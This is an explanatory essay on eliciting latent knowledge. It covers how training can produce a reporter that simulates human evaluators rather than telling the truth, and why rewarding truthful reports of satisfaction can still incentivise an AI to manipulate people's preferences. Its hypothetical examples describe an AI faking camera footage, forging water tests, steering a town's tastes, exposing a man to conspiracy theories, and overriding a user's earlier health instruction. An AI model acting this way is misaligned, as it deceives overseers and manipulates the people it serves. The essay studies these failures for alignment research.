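# Why an honest AI reporter cannot detect that people's preferences were manipulated

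## What an honest reporter is and what it was designed to catch

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is an open problem in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend. A trained system can represent facts that its overseers cannot observe. A solution to ELK would be a way to train the system to report those facts truthfully when asked. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) set out the problem for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research organisation.

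Truthful reports would be useful mainly for setting an AI system's reward. A system rewarded according to what a person can see can gain by deceiving that person. Basing the reward on truthful answers about what really happened would remove that gain. It is much less clear how such a reward would affect a plan that changes what people want without deceiving anyone. Answering that requires a fairly exact description of the reporter, the component that gives the answers.

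### The SmartVault

Christiano and colleagues base their argument on a toy example called the SmartVault, a building that holds a diamond. It has a camera, many other sensors and a large set of actuators. The right combination of actions can defeat even a sophisticated robbery, but people don't know how to find that combination, so an AI system runs the actuators for them.

The system's core is a predictor that takes the footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, then forecasts what the camera will show next. People watch some of these forecasts and judge how good each one looks. Developers train another model to imitate these judgments. The system then searches many action sequences and executes the one whose forecast this model rates highest.

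This works without anyone understanding the winning plan, which makes it both attractive and risky. A plan too complicated for a person to follow might let a thief take the diamond and leave a convincing fake, or make the camera show a picture of a diamond. The forecast looks fine, so the human judge approves the plan and the system carries it out. This is sensor tampering, in which the evidence people see looks good while the facts are bad.

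More cameras would help, including cameras that watch other cameras. Christiano and colleagues think adding them is sensible but don't want to depend on it. It may fail against a sufficiently capable system, and even if it works, they think it is dangerous to have to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the AI that guards it.

Christiano and colleagues start instead from the predictor. To forecast correctly that the camera will show a diamond after the theft, the predictor must somehow represent whatever makes the camera show one. Without any trace of the tampering in its internal state, it would have forecast an empty pedestal. They have no formal definition of "knowledge" to support this inference, and they rely on cases where the verdict is obvious. In those cases, the inference seems to hold up under mechanical scrutiny, because the forecast could not have come out right unless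 the information was somewhere in the computation.

The reporter is a second output meant to extract that information. It shares the predictor's internal computation and answers questions in ordinary language, such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?"

### Two reporters that fit the same data

Developers don't know the right answers in hard cases, so they can train the reporter only on easy ones. In these cases, a weak AI operates the vault, people can follow everything that happens, and any tampering is clumsy enough for them to spot. Developers hope that a reporter that learns to answer correctly here will still do so when the plans are harder to follow.

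To show how the hope could fail, Christiano and colleagues suppose that both the predictor and the human reason with Bayes nets. A Bayes net is a graph of variables in which arrows show which variables depend on which, and probabilities describe how. The predictor's net might have one variable for each point in space, with a value for what occupies that point. The human's net has a single variable for the diamond's location, with values like "inside the SmartVault" or "inside a robber's pack".

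One possible reporter, the direct translator, computes the human's variable from the predictor's variables. It goes through the positions, finds the diamond and gives the matching answer. Another, the human simulator, ignores nearly all of the predictor's internal state. It works out what a person would conclude from only the footage and the actions, and gives that as its answer.

Let *z* be the predictor's internal state for some plan, *v* the footage, *a* the actions and *q* a question. The direct translator outputs *f*(*q*, *z*), its translation of what the predictor represents. The human simulator outputs *h*(*q*, *v*, *a*), the answer a person would give from the footage and actions. Every training label came from a person who saw *v* and *a*, so every label equals *h*(*q*, *v*, *a*). In the easy cases the person is right, so *f* and *h* agree and both reporters score perfectly. If a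 labeller makes a mistake, the human simulator reproduces it and the direct translator doesn't, so training then favours the wrong reporter.

An honest reporter gives answers that match what the predictor represents as true. By this definition, the direct translator is honest and the human simulator is not. The difference shows up when the reporter's answers determine the reward. Suppose a plan earns 1 if the reporter answers "yes" to "Is the diamond in the vault?" and 0 if it answers "no". We can then compare three plans.

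| Plan | Camera shows | Diamond is | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lock the door before the thief arrives | Diamond | In the vault | "Yes", reward 1 | "Yes", reward 1 |
| Leave the door open | Empty pedestal | Gone | "No", reward 0 | "No", reward 0 |
| Let the thief in and feed the camera a recording | Diamond | Gone | "No", reward 0 | "Yes", reward 1 |

The training data contain plans like the first two, for which both reporters give the same answers. A strong search also finds the third. The direct translator's answers give that plan no reward, so locking the door scores higher. With the human simulator, the plan gets full reward, just as it did when people scored the footage themselves, and the search will choose it if faking the footage is easier than stopping the thief. Reward computed from an honest reporter's answers, such as the direct translator's,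 is called latent-knowledge reward.

Christiano and colleagues consider several ways to improve the training data. A human operator could devise and label tampering plans that would fool an onlooker. But a reporter that draws the best possible inferences within human concepts would also pass that test, and would still miss tampering that exploits physics no human knows. AI assistants could extend what humans understand, but gradient descent, the procedure that trains the predictor, may reach some knowledge far more easily than an assistant could explain it to people. People could even adopt the best predictive model outright, though it might contain no variable for "diamond". *ARC's first technical report*, the Alignment Research Center's announcement of the work, places the core difficulty here, in learning how to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

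### Narrow and ambitious questions

For narrow elicitation, Christiano and colleagues require the reporter to answer only questions that already mean something to the person asking, in cases where the right answer would be unambiguous to anyone who understood what had happened. One such question is whether a person is alive and unharmed.

Their border cases show the limits more clearly than the definition does. Suppose someone secretly swaps a chair for an identical one. A reporter that then answers "It is the same chair that has been there all along" has failed, because the answer is plainly false. Or suppose Alice asks Bob for the capital of France, and a tiny machine in his brain supplies "Paris" in place of his memory. The claim that he answered from what he learned at school would be plainly false.

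Now suppose Alice asks Bob for a random number and he picks 7 because machines in his brain nudged a neuron. Christiano and colleagues would accept "randomness" as the reporter's explanation, because people have no more detailed account of why someone picks 7 that the reporter could get wrong. The reporter can therefore leave out an influence on a person's choice without answering falsely, if that influence works below the level at which people explain choices.

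Ambitious elicitation would also give true answers to questions like whether something the person wouldn't approve of influenced their decision.

ARC aimed at the narrow kind partly because a training method that fails on diamonds is unlikely to do better on influence, so it made sense to start there even if the ambitious problem turned out to need solving later. But ARC also thought the narrow kind might be enough. If an AI system keeps people safe and leaves them room to grow wiser, they can later work out the hard questions about what is good, and ARC sketched a utility function on that basis. In a future that is going well, it should always be clear whether people are alive and healthy, so a borderline case means that something has already gone wrong.

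Another reason was that the report's approaches probably could not be extended to the ambitious version. According to its appendix on the subject, narrow elicitation generally misses subtle manipulation.

### Where the problem stands in 2026

In 2021 Christiano and colleagues were optimistic that by the end of 2022 they would either be well on the way to a solution or clearly understand what makes the problem difficult. There has been more progress on understanding the difficulty than on solving the problem. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, June 2026) proves a theorem that formalizes the worry about the human simulator.

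They describe the situation with causal influence diagrams, which are graphs of variables that mark an agent's decisions and its utility. The utility is the quantity that training rewards. In their running example, an AI reads measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind, and someone asks it whether the sun was shining. The developers have no record of sunshine, so the training reward cannot depend on it directly.

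An answer *y* about a variable *Y* is truthful if *Y* really equals *y*. It is honest if *y* is the most probable value according to the agent's own model, given what the agent observes:

Pr(*Y* = *y* | observations) ≥ Pr(*Y* = *y′* | observations), for every alternative *y′*.

A football referee who trusts a mistaken linesman gives an honest but false answer. Friedl and colleagues prove that honest and true answers coincide for sufficiently capable agents with enough information, so rewarding true answers looks like a promising way to get honest ones.

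The impossibility theorem shows that this route cannot guarantee an honest agent. Suppose the evaluator who scores the answers makes no mistakes during training but would make some in other situations, and the training method treats all agents that perform optimally on the training situations equally. Then training may produce an agent that simulates the evaluator instead of an honest one. The proof compares two utility functions, one that rewards reporting the most probable truth and one that rewards agreeing with the evaluator. Because the evaluator makes no mistakes during training, the two functions reward exactly the same answers there and differ only afterwards, so the training data cannot distinguish them. A companion theorem shows that if the evaluator makes mistakes during training that the agent can learn to predict, every agent that performs optimally will simulate the evaluator.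 This second result also requires some technical conditions, including that the answer affects nothing except the agent's own reward.

The paper's title is stronger than its main result. "May produce" gives no probability, and an honest reporter could still be the likely outcome of some training method. The result depends mostly on the assumption that training is indifferent between solutions that fit the data equally well. Real training methods tend to favour some of these solutions over others, so a critic can reject the assumption, but would then need to argue that training favours honesty. Christiano and colleagues spent a good part of their report on ways to make training favour the direct translator, and found none that survived their own counterexamples.

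The remaining assumptions mostly make the developers' job easier. The agent and the developers share the same set of variables, each question refers unambiguously to one of them, and the agent never misperceives its own observations. Dropping these assumptions would bring back the problem of the missing "diamond" variable and make honest training harder.

The theorem concerns feedback that depends only on a system's behaviour, so it leaves open training that uses the system's internal states. Friedl and colleagues suggest further work on feedback from interpretability methods, which try to read those states. No direct reply to the theorem seems to have appeared since, though several papers discuss issues relevant to getting around it.

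*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) focuses on a model's behaviour. The method attaches to each training example a description of how reliable its evaluator was, then deploys the model with a description of an ideal evaluator. In one test, a model judged whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition was correct, under a reward that gave too much credit for agreeing with the user. The model endorsed wrong answers 47.9% of the time after ordinary training and 21.6% of the time with the new method. An honest reporter would have had no trouble with such a narrow question, yet only six of nine training runs, which differed only in their random seed, learned the intended behaviour. The result is encouraging for a small experiment, but it does not guarantee that the method will work.

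Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose a more thorough redesign in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. Their system's training data separates "someone claimed X" from "X is true", so that developers can ask whether X is true without getting a forecast of what people would say. The system must also state in natural language the hidden variables it reasons with. They accept that this only partly solves the ELK problem, since internal representations that no sentence captures could still hold relevant beliefs, but they argue that their safety guarantees don't need a full solution. Friedl and colleagues also apply their results to non-agentic systems of this type, so a lack of goals would not by itself exempt the design.

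Researchers have had some success reading information from models' internals. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) studies a pair of models in which one describes another model's internal activations in words and the other reconstructs the activations from that description. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, so the main signal comes from the activations rather than from anyone's opinion of the description. The paper tests whether the descriptions reveal a blog author's age group, a book's period and an essay writer's native language. Qwen3-8B, a small language model, identified these attributes more accurately from descriptions of its own activations than from the text itself, under almost every phrasing of the question.

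The descriptions also contain false claims, and longer training made some of the results worse. Part of the problem is that the reconstruction goal doesn't require honesty, since a description that repeated the original text would also meet it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability, raises a similar doubt about models that verbalise activations in general. Such a model may reconstruct the original input and infer a plausible explanation from that. It would then be acting as the human simulator, answering from the visible evidence instead of reading the internal state.

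Using such readings as a training signal adds another risk, because training could teach a model to satisfy the detector. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) cites a somewhat reassuring finding by Fel and colleagues about probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's activations. A probe fitted before training stayed largely reliable even when its score was part of the training signal, as long as no gradient passed through the probe. Under that condition, training never adjusted the activations directly to move the score.

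None of this amounts to a reporter that anyone could safely rely on to check a powerful planner. But suppose someone builds one that is the direct translator for every question with an unambiguous answer and that no plan can fool, and developers compute the system's reward from its answers. The system then earns nothing for fake diamonds or doctored footage. This still leaves open what developers can reward using the reporter's truthful answers.

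## Why a true report of satisfaction can reward changing what people want

Developers with an honest reporter could safely reward some things straight away. A system rewarded for a true "yes" to whether the diamond is in the vault gains nothing by changing people's tastes, because the answer doesn't depend on how anyone feels about diamonds. But people would also want a powerful AI system to help with much broader tasks, such as running a household or a town. They want results they will be pleased with, and usually can't list them in advance. The natural way to reward that kind of help is to ask the reporter whether the people affected will be satisfied.

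A system rewarded when an honest reporter says that people are satisfied can score well by giving people more of what they want. It can also change what they want until they are satisfied with what they get, and the report would still be true.

### Two ways to raise satisfaction

Carrying out a plan *a* produces a state of the world *w*(*a*) and leaves people with preferences *θ*(*a*). Let *S*(*θ*, *w*) be how well the world *w* satisfies someone with preferences *θ*. When asked about plan *a*, an honest reporter returns *S*(*θ*(*a*), *w*(*a*)), and the search picks the plan with the highest value.

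Now compare *a* with another plan, *b*. The extra reward for choosing *b* splits into two parts:

*S*(*θ*(*b*), *w*(*b*)) − *S*(*θ*(*a*), *w*(*a*)) = [*S*(*θ*(*a*), *w*(*b*)) − *S*(*θ*(*a*), *w*(*a*))] + [*S*(*θ*(*b*), *w*(*b*)) − *S*(*θ*(*a*), *w*(*b*))]

The first bracket holds preferences fixed and measures how much better the new world satisfies them. The second holds the world fixed and measures how much better it satisfies the new preferences than the old ones. An honest reporter only has to get the total right, however it divides between the brackets, so a plan that gains only through the second bracket is rewarded as much as one that makes the same gain through the first.

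Suppose the residents of a town want a river they can swim in, but the river is filthy and they rate it 3 out of 10. Cleaning it would raise the rating to 8. The AI system that runs the town's services could instead leave the water as it is and spend several years using well-timed stories and invitations to shift the residents' interests, until they like the river as a working port and rate it 9. Cleaning gains 5 points by improving the river, while the campaign gains 6 only by changing what the residents want. An honest reporter correctly predicts an 8 for cleaning and a 9 for the campaign, so a search for the plan with the highest rating picks the campaign.

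A system can choose plans that change people's preferences without having a goal of manipulating anyone. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) point out in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* that changes in people's preferences are just one part of the environment that a system has to model to maximise its reward. A predictor that ignored these changes would forecast satisfaction badly. Once the forecasts include them, an ordinary search over plans will find the ones that increase reward by changing preferences, and a better predictor will help it find more of them.

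An honest reporter may even make plans that change what people want more likely to be chosen. If a person scored the footage, the easiest plan might be to fake a clean river and leave the residents' tastes alone. With an honest reporter, that plan gets no reward, and the next easiest may be to change what the residents want.

Christiano and colleagues at ARC discuss an AI system that gathers resources on people's behalf and is rewarded according to how happy future people are with the result. They note that manipulating those people into being happy might be much easier than doing the work, which could include making money in a competitive economy. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) raises the same concern about recommender systems, which choose the content each user sees and can gain by shifting users toward preferences that are easier to satisfy.

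The argument holds only if some available plan can change what people want, the predictor can forecast that change, and the change would earn more reward than improving the world. If a system can easily give people everything they already want, it has little to gain from changing their wants. The incentive is therefore strongest where existing wants are expensive or slow to meet, as with the river, and these are also the cases where people would most like a capable system's help.

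### Tampering, deception and changed wants

The river example also shows how changing what people want differs from the failures an honest reporter catches. In one plan, the AI sends the town's overseers footage of a clean river, while the residents can see that it is dirty. In another, the water looks clear but is contaminated, and the AI forges the test results, so the residents swim in it contentedly. In the third, the residents know exactly how dirty the river is and no longer mind. An honest reporter would answer as follows.

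| Question | Faked footage | Forged tests | Changed wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the river clean? | No | No | No |
| Does the footage show the real river? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Do the residents know its condition? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Do they feel satisfied with it? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Would they still feel satisfied if they knew all the facts about it? | No | No | Yes |

An honest reporter exposes faked footage as soon as anyone asks whether the footage is real. Forged tests are a little harder to catch, because "satisfied" can mean two things. The residents feel satisfied, and a reporter that says so is telling the truth, but they don't have the clean river they want. *S* measures whether people have what they want, so forging the tests earns little reward if the developers ask about that. If the developers ask only about feelings, they also need to ask what the residents believe or how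 they would feel if they knew the facts.

When the residents' wants have been changed, asking the reporter more questions won't uncover a false appearance, because the footage is genuine and the residents are well informed. The reporter will say that the river is dirty, but the reward depends on the residents' satisfaction, which the dirt no longer reduces.

Carroll and colleagues make a similar distinction between beliefs and preferences, though they doubt that anyone can separate the two cleanly in practice. They think it would be strange to say that a person's reward function has changed when the person sees an AI's behaviour differently only because their beliefs about the world changed. But current techniques for learning what people want mix beliefs and preferences, along with moods and passing appetites. Even a technique that separated them would need a rule for handling false beliefs,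 such as rating each outcome as the person would if their beliefs were correct. The last row of the table applies that rule.

Some plans would combine deception with changed wants. The AI might falsely tell residents that swimming in rivers is dangerous everywhere, wait until they have found other ways to spend the summer, and then tell them the truth. By then they know the facts and still don't want to swim, so an honest reporter would give a reassuring answer to every question about the outcome. Asking it how the residents lost interest in swimming would reveal the deception, because whether someone told them something false is as definite a fact as whether the diamond is in the vault.

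An honest reporter can therefore rule out many plans if developers ask how a result came about as well as what it is, because plans that depend on lies would lose their reward. The system could still change what people want without making false statements, by choosing which true things they hear and how often, flattering them, or introducing them to people whose preferences are easier to satisfy.

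### Bob and the conspiracy theories

Carroll and colleagues give the argument a precise form that extends over time. They start from the Markov decision process (MDP), a standard model of sequential decisions. At each step an agent takes an action, the state of the world changes with probabilities that depend on the old state and the action, and a reward function scores the step. An ordinary MDP has one reward function, which never changes. Their Dynamic Reward MDP (DR-MDP) drops that restriction and has five components:

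- a set of states *s* of the outside world;
- a set *Θ* of cognitive states *θ* that the person can be in, covering anything about them that affects how they rate the AI's actions, including preferences, beliefs and emotions;
- a set of actions *a* that the AI can take;
- a transition function *T*(*s′*, *θ′* | *s*, *θ*, *a*), which gives the probability of each next state of the world and of the person;
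- a reward function *R*<sub>*θ*</sub>(*s*, *a*, *s′*) for each cognitive state.

The transition function captures the AI's influence, since an action can change *θ* as well as *s*. A person can use their reward function in one cognitive state to rate steps that would happen while they were in another, just as a sober person can have firm views about what others should let them do when drunk.

The model doesn't settle which cognitive state should do the rating. One option, which Carroll and colleagues call real-time reward, is to use whatever state the person is in at each step *t* and add up the results over a horizon of *H* steps:

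Σ *R*<sub>*θ*<sub>*t*</sub></sub>(*s*<sub>*t*</sub>, *a*<sub>*t*</sub>, *s*<sub>*t*+1</sub>), for *t* = 0 to *H* − 1.

This is close to rewarding *S*(*θ*, *w*) and asking the reporter again at every step. The rating comes from the person as they are when the step begins, before that step's action has affected them.

In the paper's main example, an AI decides at each step whether to expose a man called Bob to conspiracy theories. Bob starts out in his natural state, in which he rates doing nothing at 10 and exposure at −100. Exposure makes him a conspiracy theorist, or keeps him one, and in this influenced state he rates doing nothing at −100 and exposure at 100. If the AI does nothing, he returns to his natural state. The table compares exposing him at every step with leaving him alone.

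| Step | Bob when the step begins | "Does Bob want this exposure?" | "Would Bob as he was at the start want it?" | Total if always exposed | Total if never exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Natural | "No" (−100) | "No" | −100 | 10 |
| 2 | Influenced | "Yes" (+100) | "No" | 0 | 20 |
| 3 | Influenced | "Yes" (+100) | "No" | 100 | 30 |
| 4 | Influenced | "Yes" (+100) | "No" | 200 | 40 |

A system that plans one or two steps ahead scores higher by leaving Bob alone. If it plans three or more steps ahead, exposing him every time scores higher than inaction or any mixture of the two. Over *H* steps, constant exposure earns 100*H* − 200 and constant inaction earns 10*H*, so the gap keeps growing. Carroll and colleagues also prove a more general result about long horizons.

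The honest reporter answers correctly throughout. At the first step, it reports that Bob strongly objects, and the system takes the full loss of 100. From the second step on, it reports that he wants more, and the resulting reward soon makes up for the loss. If someone asks what the original Bob would have thought, the reporter answers that correctly too, but that answer doesn't affect the real-time reward.

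Whether the AI influenced Bob depends on what would have happened otherwise. Carroll and colleagues compare each policy with the inaction policy, under which the AI always does nothing and Bob stays natural. By their definition, an AI has an incentive to influence a person's reward function when every policy that is best by the chosen measure makes that function develop differently than it would under inaction. When the measure is real-time reward, Bob's case meets this definition at horizons of three or more.

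The two Bobs disagree about every step, even the steps when only the other would be present. Natural Bob rates four steps of exposure at −400 in total and four steps of inaction at 40. Influenced Bob rates them at 400 and −400. No policy is best by both sets of ratings, so Carroll and colleagues call the situation normatively ambiguous.

They assume throughout that the system's designers already know all of a person's possible reward functions and how actions would change them. They think this assumption strengthens their conclusion, because the difficulty remains even with full information about what people want. The assumption also makes the example a fair test of honest reporting, which would at best supply that information.

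Carroll and colleagues argue that the disagreement remains even if we treat Bob's preferences as one more fact about the world and apply a single, fixed reward function to everything, as *S*(*θ*, *w*) formally does. Such a function may rate each step by the preferences Bob has at that step, in which case it is the same as real-time reward and recommends exposing him. Or it may leave open which of his preferences to use, in which case the disagreement remains unresolved.

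The story is an imperfect illustration of changed wants because conspiracy theories are usually false. An honest reporter could say that influenced Bob holds false beliefs, which would make this partly a case of deception. But the same numbers would fit if the AI drew someone into following a football club using only accurate match reports.

### How much the numbers prove

A defender of real-time reward can say that the AI ought to influence Bob because 200 is more than 40. Carroll and colleagues answer that this argument relies on two contested assumptions: that a person's good over time is the sum of their good at each moment, and that Bob's ratings in different cognitive states are on a common scale.

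The incentive depends on the second assumption. *Optimisation in manipulating humans* describes a typical failure in which an AI maximises whatever utility function the human agrees to. Such an AI does best if the human agrees to the function it can most easily push to a high value, but rescaling the functions changes which one that is. If all of influenced Bob's ratings are divided by ten, his preferences stay the same and he still firmly favours exposure. But constant exposure then scores 110 points less than constant inaction at every horizon, so the incentive disappears.

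An honest reporter could say which scale is right only if there is a fact about how strongly one version of Bob feels compared with the other, and philosophers dispute whether comparisons of this kind make sense. If there is no such fact, the developers' choice of scale partly decides whether the AI has a reason to change Bob.

Letting Bob adjust his own ratings doesn't help much. Over four steps, natural Bob could protect himself by rating the first exposure below −260. Influenced Bob could respond by raising his ratings, and neither would have a reason to stop. Carroll and colleagues compare this to strategic voting.

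A cruder scale works better for Bob. Suppose each step earns 1 if he wants what the AI is doing and 0 if he doesn't. Four steps of inaction then earn 4 and four steps of exposure earn 3, because natural Bob was already content and the first exposure loses a point that the system never recovers. This scale wouldn't protect the residents of the river town, because they begin unsatisfied. Changing what they want raises the reward for a step from 0 to 1, so the system has an incentive to do it whenever cleaning the river would take longer than changing their wants.

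Bob's numbers therefore show that a system can have an incentive to change what people want even when the answers are truthful. They don't show how often this incentive will arise, which depends on how the developers score satisfaction, how far ahead the system plans and how much people lack at the start.

### Which changes an honest reporter would expose

According to ARC, an honest reporter should still reveal some drastic kinds of interference with people's minds, even with narrow elicitation. Christiano and colleagues imagine a camera showing people who live normal, healthy-looking lives, and list what might actually be happening. The footage might not come from the camera, or the camera might be pointing at a moving picture. The figures might be automata, actors trained to look happy, or even the original people with tiny computers controlling some of their neurons.

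In all these cases, things look normal only because someone has worked to make them look that way. Someone who replaces the residents with moving pictures, or controls a person's neurons, could show almost anything, and has to take care to imitate an ordinary afternoon or that person's usual behaviour. The ordinary explanation for what the camera shows is that the AI looked after people and they went on living as before. That explanation is false in these cases, so an honest reporter can't give it.

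The reporter doesn't have to explain a process too strange for people to follow. Christiano and colleagues would accept "it just happened by chance", as long as the reporter doesn't pass the process off as the ordinary one. That condition is enough to rule out some plans for making the river town content. If an AI replaced the residents with cheerful impostors, or controlled their brains to produce cheerful behaviour, an honest reporter would not say the residents were fine.

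Christiano and colleagues concede that their kind of elicitation can't distinguish "noise in the environment" from a clever plan that works for reasons people don't understand. It can reveal whether people are really safe, by whatever strange means, or are dead and merely appear happy on camera. But with a subtler change, such as a change of heart, it can't reveal whether the change happened by accident or somebody engineered it by an unfamiliar route.

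Christiano and colleagues give several examples of how people's preferences could be manipulated. Someone might talk with a skilled manipulator and come away with a position they wouldn't really endorse. A virus might alter a person's long-term values while causing almost no visible symptoms. Or a person might watch a ten-second advertisement, designed by a brilliant marketer who wants the world to make more paperclips, and decide five years later to spend their life making them. Looking back over those five years of thinking, they find nothing wrong. The remedy the researchers propose doesn't involve detecting the influence. They say they wouldn't even ask the AI about tiny machines in someone's neurons if the machines weren't currently doing much.

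As with the tiny machines that supplied "Paris" or nudged someone toward the number 7, detection depends on whether an influence makes people's usual explanation false. Ordinary persuasion leaves it true, so it goes undetected. Suppose someone asks the reporter why a resident stopped caring about swimming. It might truthfully answer that she read some articles about the port, went to a few events there with friends and came to like the place. People's everyday understanding of how tastes change includes articles and friends, but it rarely explains why one article persuaded someone and another didn't. If the AI chose that article from ten thousand because it was the most likely to persuade her, the whole explanation is still true.

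Examining the resident more closely wouldn't reveal anything either. She might have come across the same article by accident, read it in the same mood and reached the same conclusion. Her brain would have worked normally in both cases, and only the way the article reached her would differ. Developers could ask the reporter about that too, but whether choosing to show her the article was influence she wouldn't approve of is the kind of question ARC set aside as ambitious.

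### Whether satisfied people have lost anything

Some readers will doubt that any problem remains. If people have what they want, are glad to have it and know all the relevant facts, perhaps they have lost nothing and the AI deserves its reward.

Carroll and colleagues begin their paper with a case that tests this view. Alice, who has health problems, asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to ignore those instructions and help her order fast food. If the assistant's training rewards her future satisfaction, it may have learned that soothing her worries about health produces more satisfaction than constantly encouraging good habits. The best policy by that measure is to disregard her original request and support unhealthy eating. At the end Alice is, in the paper's words, "truly satisfied" and endorses what the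 assistant did, though she would have been horrified by it when she made the original request.

Alice has lost her health, and an honest reporter would confirm this if asked, since whether someone is ill is a narrow question. Developers could protect Alice by adding health to the reward, as they could protect the town by adding the cleanliness of the river. But they would then be rewarding health because they think it matters, whether or not Alice still does. This works only for goods they can list beforehand, and they chose to reward satisfaction because they couldn't list everything.

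Someone who holds that satisfaction is all that matters can reject even this reply and say that health is good for Alice only as long as she cares about it. That position has a strange consequence if an AI can give people preferences *θ*\* that every possible world satisfies completely, so that *S*(*θ*\*, *w*) is at its maximum for every *w*. A system rewarded for satisfaction would then have no reason to improve anything else. It could stop cleaning rivers and treating illness, as long as it kept people's preferences at *θ*\*. Few people would hand over control of their town on those terms, and those who would refuse include people whose preferences the AI is about to replace.

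Developers ask about satisfaction partly to learn whether the system has helped. The answer can show this when people's preferences formed independently of the plan, because satisfied people must then have got something they already wanted. When the plan also determines the preferences, this information is lost, because a true "yes" is equally compatible with good help and with no help.

The objection is still right that a change in what people want isn't a harm in itself, and that the later person's view deserves some weight. Alice might have come to think that her diet was making her miserable for the sake of a few extra months of life. An assistant that held her to her first request forever would have given her earlier wishes permanent authority over her later ones. People also go to teachers and therapists partly to change, and Carroll and colleagues note that beneficial influence can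 be the main point of an educational assistant or a therapy chatbot.

Carroll and colleagues give another example, about a woman called Diana who lies tired on the couch, scrolling through bad news on her phone. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out, which makes her energetic, or leave her as she is. Tired Diana rates being left alone at 10 and a nudge at −100. Energetic Diana rates being left alone at −100 and a nudge at 100. The ratings and the effects of each action are the same as in Bob's case, so a system earning real-time reward would nudge Diana for the same reason that it would expose Bob to conspiracy theories. Yet many people who think the AI should leave Bob alone will think it should get Diana off the couch. Carroll and colleagues don't insist that it should, since Diana may have every right to be left in peace.

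If those people are right about both cases, no rule based only on the ratings and how they change can give the correct answer in both. Carroll and colleagues accept that this conclusion depends partly on how little the model contains, and that more information might distinguish the cases. An honest reporter could supply some of that information, such as that Bob now believes false theories and that the exercise is good for Diana's heart.

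There are no such facts to report when neither set of preferences rests on a mistake. Whatever a social media system shows people will draw them toward some hobbies, destinations or political parties and away from others, often without misleading them about anything. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) concludes that once preference change is part of the model, alignment remains underdetermined until someone decides which changes count as improvements. It reserves the strictest requirements for systems that persist, personalise what they do or have a large influence on people, and accepts simpler models of preference for systems whose influence is slight and temporary. By that standard, satisfaction may be a good measure for an AI that recommends a restaurant for the evening, but not for one that spends years deciding what a town reads about its river.

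## ARC's reply: let people outside the outcome judge it

In the river town, the plan has changed the people who rate its result. Christiano and colleagues at ARC accept that a narrow reporter misses this kind of influence, but they would keep that reporter and change whose ratings set the reward, rather than require a more ambitious reporter. Someone who doesn't live in the outcome would ask the reporter what happens there, then rate the outcome. To guard against influence on that person too, the AI would consult many possible versions of them.

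Narrow elicitation can't be used to ask the reporter how good a plan's consequences are, because the question is far too open. Judging the distant future may also require ideas that nobody has yet, for instance about whether some alien form of life matters morally. Christiano and colleagues therefore want to build the reward from small judgments that people can already make, and leave the large ones to people who will be better able to make them. Under this approach, which they call indirect normativity, developers specify a process by which people could work out what is good instead of defining it themselves. The AI then aims at what it predicts the process would conclude.

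### Delegating one day at a time

Suppose the process starts with Nora, who lives in the river town. The AI is considering several actions, each of which leads to a different possible world, and most of those worlds contain a version of Nora as she would be tomorrow. In its simplest form, the procedure runs like this:

1. Nora asks the reporter what happens to each of these versions over the next 24 hours. She can find out whether they have eaten, whether anyone has hurt them, and whether the woman on camera really is her.
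2. She picks the version whose decisions she would trust most, called *H*<sub>1</sub>. If one version gets dinner and another misses a meal, she will probably pick the first. She could also pick somebody else, for example if she is about to die or thinks another person would choose more wisely.
3. *H*<sub>1</sub> picks *H*<sub>2</sub> in the same way, from the same range of possible worlds. *H*<sub>1</sub> doesn't exist yet, so the AI has to predict her choice.
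4. *H*<sub>2</sub> picks *H*<sub>3</sub>, and so on for a long time, up to a final delegate, *H*<sub>limit</sub>.
5. The AI takes the action that it predicts *H*<sub>limit</sub> would like best.

Nora only has to judge a single day, using questions that a narrow reporter can answer. Later delegates have had much longer to learn, so they can form opinions about the far future that Nora can't. In a fuller version, every delegate would also help choose between worlds, so their opinions about what should happen would develop along with their choice of successor. Christiano and colleagues think almost the same procedure could work for a firm or a neighbourhood.

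The AI doesn't need to know in detail what *H*<sub>limit</sub> would say. It can keep people safe, gather resources and influence on their behalf, and wait for them to decide how to use these. Christiano and colleagues assume that people would accept AI systems that mostly wait, and that keeping people safe and fairly happy wouldn't interfere with gathering resources. They also assume that both the people and the AI can reason competently about the procedure.

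Small mistakes could build up along such a chain. Christiano and colleagues reply that ordinary life has the same risk, because people's choices today affect who they will be tomorrow, and anyone who hopes to grow wiser relies on a similar "bucket brigade". That is a fair answer for mistakes people make on their own. It is weaker when a powerful system can choose what reaches them, because the system can search for thousands of small changes that all push them in one direction. The campaign to make the residents love the port would pass every 24-hour check, since they would be fed, safe and healthy each day. Delegation alone could therefore end with a delegate who loves the port.

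Two alignment researchers made related points in the comments on the Alignment Research Center's announcement of the work. Charlie Steiner argued that people sometimes make catastrophic judgments, and that optimisation might push an AI's plans towards the limits of what people can judge. Ramana Kumar noted that what someone believes can depend on how they came to believe it, even if everything else is the same. He read ARC as putting that problem off for as long as possible. The delay is reasonable when the question is whether a diamond is in a vault, because the answer doesn't depend on how anyone reaches it. It is harder to justify for delegation, where the AI's target is the opinion a person reaches at the end of a long process.

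Wei Dai, a frequent writer on AI alignment, asked in the same comments how the procedure improved on the version Christiano proposed in 2012. That version defined the AI's goal as the output of a program that would take an extremely long time to run. Christiano worried that an AI could be capable enough to gain power but unable to reason about such an abstract definition. The new version relies on easier predictions about how people behave, and on predictions about the future that any power-seeking AI would need to make anyway.

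Dai doubted that this was enough. A delegate might live in a future that the AI considers very unlikely, and the AI could seek power without understanding such futures. Christiano replied that he had in mind delegates very similar to the people who will actually exist, and that ideally each would say only what they want for their own future. He added that this doesn't quite work, because by the time a delegate asks for something, the AI may have failed to gather the resources to provide it, and it may be too late to fix that. The procedure therefore has to compare that delegate's future with others in which the AI prepared better.

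### Separating the judge from the inhabitants

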